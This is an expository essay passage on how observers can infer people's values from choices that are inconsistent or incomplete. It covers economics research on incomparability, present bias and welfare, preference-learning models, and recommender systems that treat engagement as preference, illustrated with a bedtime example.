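Another approach is to let people choose more than one option. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) showed 138 people 50 menus of gift cards and let them select as many as they liked from each. At the end, the computer picked one menu at random. People who had selected everything on it received a random item, while the others chose again and lost money if they departed from their earlier selection. The choices of 100 participants came close to a complete ranking that allowed ties, and 83 percent of those rankings contained at least one tie.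 Some of these ties may be indecision, because someone who could not compare two options might also have selected both to put off the decision.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes and colleagues let some participants openly defer their choices. Some of these participants were consistent whenever they chose, and departed from the standard model only by sometimes deferring. Incomplete preferences explained most of these people's behavior better than a complete ranking did.

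Putting off a decision about whether to go to bed means staying up. A woman who is undecided at 11 p.m. is still awake at 11:30, and her diary looks the same as if she had preferred to stay up.

### Why inconsistent choices can be sensible

A person who swaps too freely between options she can't rank can end up with a worse one. Suppose the woman has planned the improved dinner. She cancels it for an early night, which she can't rank against it, and then gives up the early night for the plain dinner, which she can't rank against sleep either. She ends up with a dinner that is clearly worse than the one she first planned.

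Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that people can avoid this by keeping what they have until something clearly better comes along. The woman would then refuse the first swap. But if she had originally planned an early night, she would have kept that plan too. An observer who treats every choice as a preference will conclude that she prefers dinner to sleep in one case and sleep to dinner in the other. Economists call this habit of keeping what one has status quo bias and often count it as an error, yet it protects her from harm. Her underlying ranking can still be consistent across the options it covers.

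In the introduction to *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler explains that such a person has a range of exchange rates, rather than the single marginal rate of substitution that economists usually assume. A person can end up with a range by judging every change by several reasonable standards and accepting it only if it passes all of them.

Suppose the woman has 15 hours to divide between sleep and other time, and that other time is again worth 90 × ln(hours) points. By one standard, sleep is worth 9 points an hour, so she should sleep five hours. By another, it is worth 11.25 points an hour, so she should sleep seven. If she changes her routine only when the change is better by both standards, she will keep her current amount of sleep if it is anywhere between five and seven hours. At six hours, an hour of sleep is worth 54 minutes of other time by the first standard and about 68 by the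 second.

An economist who assumed a single rate would infer that she valued the last hour of each equally, whether she slept five and a half hours or six and a half. But within the band, her hours depend on the routine she happened to start with.

Small rewards could reveal such a band. At six hours, she would need more than 1 point per extra hour to sleep longer, and more than 1.25 points to sleep less. Someone with a single rate would adjust slightly for any reward. But habit and the effort of rearranging an evening would also make people ignore small rewards.

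Someone with a single rate might ask more to lose an hour of sleep than they would pay to gain one, but that difference should almost disappear for a single minute. For someone with a band, a gap in the price per minute remains however short the time. Mandler argues that this gap can explain why people seem to weigh losses more heavily than gains, without assuming that losses are more painful.

If the woman can't compare sleep with waking time and sticks with whatever she is already doing, she will stay up late and then lie in as long as her job allows. An observer could easily mistake this for present bias. Asking her at noon might again help, since she would have no firm plan if she can't compare the two.

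Some choices are mistakes even when she is undecided, such as taking the plain dinner when she could have had the improved one on the same terms.

### Letting people answer "incomparable"

Programs that learn from comparisons often discard a pair if the person can't choose. Drago and colleagues keep these pairs because they show where a person's values conflict. In their model, a person comparing two options can answer that the first is better, the second is better, the two are equal, or the two are incomparable.

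Each option has a separate score on each value. The scores already include the weights, so someone who starts to care twice as much about health has health scores twice as large. A gap is the first option's score minus the second's. With two values, health and career, the four answers get these strengths:

first is better: (health gap + career gap) / 2

second is better: −(health gap + career gap) / 2

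equal: α

incomparable: k × |health gap − career gap| + β

Here k measures how strongly conflict pushes the person toward "incomparable", while α and β measure a general readiness to give the last two answers. With more than two values, the last line uses the standard deviation of the gaps. The softmax formula then turns the strengths into probabilities. With k = 0.4, α = 1 and β = 0, they come out as follows, in rounded percentages:

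| Health gap | Career gap | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 48 | 17 |
| +3 | +3 | 84 | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| +8 | −1 | 46 | 0 | 4 | 51 |
| +3 | −4 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 77 |
| +8 | −6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 98 |

The third row shows that the model allows trade-offs. A large gain in health often outweighs a small loss to her career, but about half the time she says she can't compare the options.

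With a rich enough set of comparisons, an observer can always work out the differences in total score between options, but even unlimited answers leave some things unknown. With two values, the answers don't show which value is which, although the options usually make that obvious. More seriously, gaps of +3 and −4 with k = 0.4 give the same probabilities as gaps of +6.5 and −7.5 with k = 0.2. The two gaps sum to −1 in both cases, and doubling the difference between them cancels the halving of k. The observer therefore can't tell a woman who feels strongly about both values from one who feels less strongly but is quicker to call options incomparable.

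With three or more values, infinitely many sets of scores fit the answers. For example, gaps of 2, −1 and −1 have the same sum and spread as gaps of about 1.73, −1.73 and 0. We therefore can't tell from her answers whether an option is a little worse for her on two values or worse by more on just one. Drago and colleagues suspect that any method using only these four answers would have a similar limit.

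The extra answer also makes learning harder. A program usually starts with a guess and keeps adjusting it to improve the fit. When people can only say which option is better, the standard model's error is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, so the program can't get stuck above the bottom. An "incomparable" answer creates two valleys. With the numbers above, gaps of +7 and −7 give that answer a probability of 98 percent, and so do gaps of −7 and +7. Halfway between them, both gaps are zero and the probability falls to 17 percent. A program that starts in the wrong valley would have to make the fit worse to reach the right one.

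Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more values, no model that meets a few basic requirements can avoid this. If the program settles on a fit that isn't the best one, their accuracy guarantee includes an error that more data does not remove and that can be larger when people answer "incomparable" more often. They describe a way to find the best fit for two values, but the problem remains unsolved for three.

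The model assumes that people say "incomparable" because their values conflict, but they might also say it because they know too little about the options. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* raises the objection that people may be unable to tell incommensurability from uncertainty or indifference. Follow-up questions could help distinguish them. If someone is indifferent, a small improvement to one option should settle the choice. If they are uncertain, more information should often settle it. If neither helps, a conflict of values becomes more likely.

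### Weights that people construct as they choose

An incomplete ranking can still be stable, but the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic suggested that people often construct their preferences only when they have to answer a question. In experiments in the early 1970s, many people chose a bet with a high chance of a modest prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the second bet. Setting a price seems to draw attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

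If the woman constructs her weights in this way, it may make no sense to ask which of her answers is biased, because she had no earlier values for them to depart from. *Choices without preferences* (2025) uses incomplete preferences to explain "coherent arbitrariness", in which an irrelevant number sways a person's first answer and later answers fit with that first one. For example, the woman might settle on a price of $60 for a quiet hotel room if she is first asked whether she would pay $90, but $35 if she is first asked about $20. Either way, she would offer a bit more for a quiet room with thick curtains, so either set of prices could pass a consistency test.

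There are limits to how far people construct their preferences when asked. No way of asking would make most people prefer three hours of sleep to eight if the extra sleep took nothing from the rest of their day. In the study of rental homes, people's reported weights closely matched their choices, which also suggests that people can have definite weights. But the participants had just made 100 choices and may have formed those weights while choosing. Measuring the same trade-off by several methods on different days would be a better test. If the answers agreed, the weight would probably be settled.

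People can also set a weight deliberately. Chang argues that when two options are on a par, a person can create a reason for one of them by committing to it. If the woman resolved in January to protect her sleep, an observer could use her later choices to predict what she would do in March, but those choices would not show that her late nights in December had been mistakes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), object to treating preferences as the basic facts about what people value, partly because a utility function gives each option a single score, which implies that people can rank any two options. The model above avoids that assumption by scoring each value separately, but it still leaves out the woman's reasons. If she chose dinner because her friend was leaving the next day, knowing that would help an observer predict her choice when the friend moves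 back to town. A weight on friendship fitted to that one evening could easily mislead the observer.

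## Which of a person's conflicting choices should count

Even someone who can put all her values on one scale can make choices that conflict. At noon, the woman with a present bias plans to be in bed by eleven, but at eleven she watches another episode. So far we have called the late choice the mistake because we assumed 7 points of tiredness and a present bias of 0.6, which meant that staying up left her 2 points worse off.

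A different explanation also fits the same two choices. Suppose tiredness really takes away only 4.2 points and the episode adds 5, but at noon she discounts the pleasure to 0.6 of its worth because it is still hours away, while counting the tiredness in full. She would still choose bed at noon (3 against 4.2) and the episode at night (5 against 4.2). Here the noon plan is the mistake, and staying up leaves her 0.8 points better off. Calling either choice a bias therefore adds a judgment about which one shows what she values.

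### Counting only what she never contradicts

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), the economists Bernheim and Rangel propose a rule that, for as long as possible, avoids judging which choices should count. Under this rule, one option is clearly better than another only if the person never chooses the other when the first is available. The rule ignores features of the situation that may sway her but an outsider has no reason to care about, such as when she decides or the order of a menu.

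The rule can never rank options in a circle. Suppose A were clearly better than B, B than C, and C than A. If a person had to choose one of the three, she could not choose B with A available, C with B available, or A with C available, so she would have no option left.

In the bedtime case, at night she prefers any episode longer than 42 minutes to bed, but at noon she prefers only those longer than 70. Bed is therefore clearly better than a 30-minute episode, and a 90-minute film is clearly better than bed. The rule gives no answer for anything between 42 and 70 minutes, including the 50-minute episode. If her present bias weakened to 0.95, this range would shrink to between 66.5 and 70 minutes. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their rule approaches ordinary revealed preference as a person's inconsistencies shrink.

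Treating "the episode, chosen at noon" and "the episode, chosen at night" as different options would make her choices consistent, but it would also make them useless to anyone deciding for her. If her sister has to decide whether to switch off the router at eleven, "the episode, chosen by her sister" is a third option, which the woman has never faced.

Asking her which of her choices should count doesn't help either. If we ask at noon, her answer is another choice made at noon, just as far from the evening as the first. The same is true if we ask what she would want herself to choose, or offer her a commitment device. Bernheim and Rangel point out that we could keep asking which of these answers should count, with no natural stopping point.

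### Reasons to leave some choices out

For the 50-minute episode, when she chooses at noon, she picks bed, but when she chooses at night, she picks the episode, so an observer has to ignore some of her choices to infer which she values more.

The least controversial reason to ignore a choice is that the person misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the street, although they know that traffic comes from the right, and we don't infer from this that they want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that a person makes when she misunderstands her options and contradicts when she understands them. By that definition, the woman in our example made a mistake if she stayed up because she thought the episode lasted half an hour. But she usually knows how long it lasts, both at noon and at night. If she underestimates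 the harm of short nights, she probably does so at both times, which would be a reason to ignore both choices.

Evidence about the brain could favor one of them. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that after repeated drug use, reminders of the drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, so choices made near such reminders should not count. If researchers found that the countdown to the next episode had a similar effect, we would have a reason to ignore her night choices.

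An observer might instead count only decisions that a person makes all at once, and ignore those she makes in stages. Bernheim and Rangel show that for a present-biased person spreading her spending over a lifetime, this rule makes her view at the start decisive. Later she can no longer choose what has already happened, so nobody can observe how she would weigh it. The rule doesn't resolve the bedtime conflict, though, because each of her choices is a single decision, and noon is the same for her whatever she does in the evening.

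Simple choices may also deserve more trust than complicated ones. A shopper might choose strawberry jam over any one other flavor but buy nothing from a display of thirty. For the same reason, we could ignore what she picks from a long menu of films at midnight. But choosing between bed and one more episode is as simple at midnight as at any other time, so complexity is no reason to discount that choice.

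Finally, an observer could go by whatever she chooses most often. At every moment before eleven she favors bed, so counting moments supports the plan. But she may rarely think about bedtime until it arrives, and counting the occasions when she faces the decision supports the episode. She may also decide best in a situation that rarely occurs.

### Using known mistakes to recover preferences

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, accept that observers need assumptions and look for ones that hardly anybody would dispute. For example, they assume that people value money equally whether a coin lands heads or tails. Under that assumption, someone's bets can reveal a false belief about the coin, which an observer can then use to interpret her other choices.

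Their earlier paper, *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), gives an example. After seeing three heads in a row, a person accepts lower stakes to bet on tails, so she must believe that tails is now more likely than heads. She also prefers a gamble that gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Given her belief, we can infer that she likes oranges more than apples. But the gamble she prefers gives her less fruit and no better chance of oranges, so her choice reveals her preference for oranges without helping her get them.

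The method also works for beliefs about one's own behavior. Suppose that at noon we offer the woman a dollar if she correctly predicts whether she will go to bed or watch the episode. The dollar is too small to affect what she does. If she always bets on bed and always loses, she is wrong about herself. The bet is harder to interpret if she sometimes does go to bed, because she may have made it to give herself a reason to go.

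Losing the bet shows that her forecast was wrong, but her plan may still have been right. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who wants to give birth without anesthetics and predicts that she will, but asks for them during labor. Two explanations fit this reversal. She may have failed to imagine the pain, in which case her later choice is the better guide. Or she may still want a natural birth but be unable to go through with it, in which case her earlier choice is the better guide.

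Further evidence can sometimes distinguish between these explanations. If the woman can't imagine at noon how she will feel at night, her plans should vary with how she feels when she makes them, and be stricter on days when she is tired. Weak self-control alone would not produce that pattern.

Kőszegi and Rabin also suggest a way to compare experiences that a person has in different states. We ask about each experience while she is in the relevant state, and let her pay with something whose value doesn't depend on how she feels, such as retirement savings. They designed this for people who misjudge states they aren't in, but we can adapt it to present bias. At eleven she would give up 8.3 points of savings for the episode, because she counts later money at only 0.6 of its value. The next morning she would give up 11.7 points to feel rested. Her bias inflates both figures by the same proportion,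 so the ratio is still 5 to 7 and bed is the better choice. This assumes that she judges an experience most accurately while she is having it, and Kőszegi and Rabin note that the opposite may be true of impulsive consumption.

Even a perfectly rational person's choices are not enough to establish what would be best for her. Suppose a woman would be happier if her streaming service shut down at eleven, but she never blocks it herself. She may wrongly expect to resist the next episode, or she may know that she won't but find it humiliating to lock herself out. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that an observer cannot distinguish these two cases from simple choices, although she is making a mistake only in the first.

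### What she would choose after reflection

A common proposal is to count the choices people would make under better conditions. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea of nudging people toward better decisions, call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines this definition and several like it. In the bedtime case, requiring complete self-control assumes the answer, because it treats the choice made at night as a failure to carry out the plan.

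We could let people say what counts as a mistake. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), participants first said which rules of consistency they wanted their decisions to follow, then chose between lotteries. They could reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had endorsed, and many revised their choices to fit the rules. This is good evidence that people regard some of their own inconsistencies as errors.

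But a rule of consistency doesn't show which of two conflicting choices to change. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Such a large difference is hard to defend, but it is just as hard to say which price is wrong. Similarly, the woman might agree that the time of day should not affect her bedtime, but she could follow that principle by always going to bed or always staying up.

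### Whether there is a consistent chooser underneath

Infante and colleagues think the search for corrected preferences relies on an unrealistic picture of people. It treats each person as if she contained a perfectly rational agent with settled preferences, whose wishes are distorted by ordinary human psychology. Nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

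They illustrate the problem with Joe, who visits a cafeteria and takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. Someone with Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited intelligence, knowledge and self-control would know exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which is better, he makes no error in reasoning by following his inclination to take whichever is at the front. If we required a rational person to have a fixed preference, he might have to pick one arbitrarily, and we would learn nothing about Joe from it.

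The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify what matters most to a person without imagining an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, he presumably prefers fruit to cake. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues answer that Joe may also value small pleasures and some spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror. But if he had reached the cafeteria with only enough money for fruit, he might have regretted missing the cake. Asking him which situation brings out his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when we ask.

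Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends corrected preferences in another way, by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is roughly how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which is whether her attitudes fit together. If corrected preferences are a standard of coherence for judging her attitudes, they need not belong to an agent inside her. This answers the complaint about unrealistic psychology. It helps less with the bedtime conflict, because she could make her attitudes coherent by changing either choice.

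The objection doesn't apply to every conflict. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clear mistakes, as when a household picks the more expensive of two contracts for the same electricity. Their argument applies where sound reasoning leaves the answer open, and in those cases an observer should not report a single corrected weight.

### For and against the plan

One reason to favor the plan is that at noon the episode and the tiredness are both in the future, so neither gets extra weight for being close. Another is that even at eleven on Monday night, with the episode about to start, she would choose to go to bed on time if she had to make the same choice on Monday and Tuesday. At that moment, watching on Monday is worth 0.8 points to her, but watching on Tuesday is worth −1.2, because Tuesday's episode counts for 3 points and the tiredness for 4.2. Watching on both nights would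 therefore be worth −0.4 points. She departs from the plan only when she can treat Monday as an exception and still expect to go to bed on time on Tuesday.

Someone who thinks she undervalues distant pleasures will reply that on Monday she also undervalues Tuesday's. Bernheim and Rangel mention the related argument that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. But if that is true of the episode, it should also be true of the tiredness, which she feels in full only the next morning. The comparison using retirement savings treats both this way and favors going to bed.

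We also have good reason to distrust plans. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Even choices made a week ahead depended on how people felt when they made them. A woman who plans her week after a terrible night may likewise make her plan too strict.

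Plans also leave out whatever she learns later. At noon she doesn't know that an old friend will call at half past ten. An early night is easy to promise at noon, because she doesn't have to give up anything until the evening. If the plan always took priority, she could end up well rested but enjoy few of her evenings, and she might reasonably decide that the extra sleep wasn't worth it.

When someone plans an early night but at eleven chooses to stay up, the plan should usually count for more than the later choice if she makes the same plan in different moods and nothing she learns by eleven would have changed it. A resolution made with a hangover on New Year's Day, to be asleep by ten every night for a year, should count for much less. If she has good reasons on both sides, an observer can report a range for how much weight she gives sleep, without narrowing it further.

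### Software that learns from use

Companies that choose videos or posts based on past behavior also have to decide which choices count, often for people who never made a plan. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take them away.

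In their model, a user has two systems. One is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. The other looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. Suppose the woman opens a video app in bed:

- Each video is worth v points on average to the forward-looking system for as long as it stays interested, and takes time that would otherwise be worth W points, here in sleep.
- After each video, the forward-looking system wants to continue with probability q.
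- Each video hooks the impulsive system with probability p. If it does, she watches the next one automatically, whether or not she still wants to.

She gets v − W points from each video until she has had enough. After that she loses W points on every further video that she watches on impulse. On average:

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.75, making the videos harder to stop watching has these effects:

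| Chance that a video hooks her | Videos watched | Benefit in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 |
| 75% | 7 | 1 |
| 80% | 8 | 0 |
| Above 80% | 0 | 0 |

When p is above 80 percent, opening the app would leave her worse off, so she stops using it. A company that raised p to get the longest sessions would stop at the point where she gains nothing from them. It would see her sessions get steadily longer and count that as success until she suddenly quit.

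Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the company leaves p at zero and improves the videos so that q rises to 0.8, she watches five videos and gains 5 points. In the table, she also watches five when half the videos hook her, but gains only 3, so session length alone can't distinguish the two cases. Videos that are hard to stop watching aren't always bad either, since the ones that hook her may also be the ones she values most. If v rises from 2 to 2.5 as p rises from zero to 50 percent, she gains 5 points instead of 4.

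The company in this model wants to benefit its users but fails because it treats their behavior as their preference. That result depends on whose benefit we measure. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they treat the forward-looking system's preferences as the person's actual ones. If the woman really enjoyed each video she watches on impulse, by 1.5 points, longer sessions would be good for her, and the same viewing data would support the opposite conclusion. Infante and colleagues would also question whether a person's reflective side has a complete set of preferences of its own. They argue that slow, conscious thinking evolved after automatic thinking, to support it, and may not be able to make every decision alone.

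A theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann shows that behavior alone cannot separate goals from planning errors. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong proposes that researchers deliberately supply the missing judgments, starting from how people already tell values from errors. One clue is regret about a decision itself, such as "I knew it was wrong when I did it." Another is what people consider irrelevant. If a random number changes what a buyer will pay for a product, nearly everyone calls that a bias. If she offers less after the seller insults her, it is less clear whether that is a bias, and if the insult is broadcast to the world, Armstrong considers her response perfectly rational.

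Armstrong proposes that researchers first decide which emotions, and which of the stories people tell about themselves, matter most. They would train a program to recognize these, and only then let it interpret what people say about their values and ask them questions. Training it on statements that people have labeled as honest or misleading would still depend on human judgment. He admits that people's values are inconsistent, and that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently.

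Stating assumptions openly still helps, because people can object to them. The makers of a bedtime app could tell users that it follows the bedtime they set at noon unless they change it after a five-minute wait. A user who finds her noon plans too strict could turn this off. The makers could also show how much the assumption changes the result. For the woman in our example, a short night takes away 7 points if her noon plan counts and 4.2 if her choice at night does.
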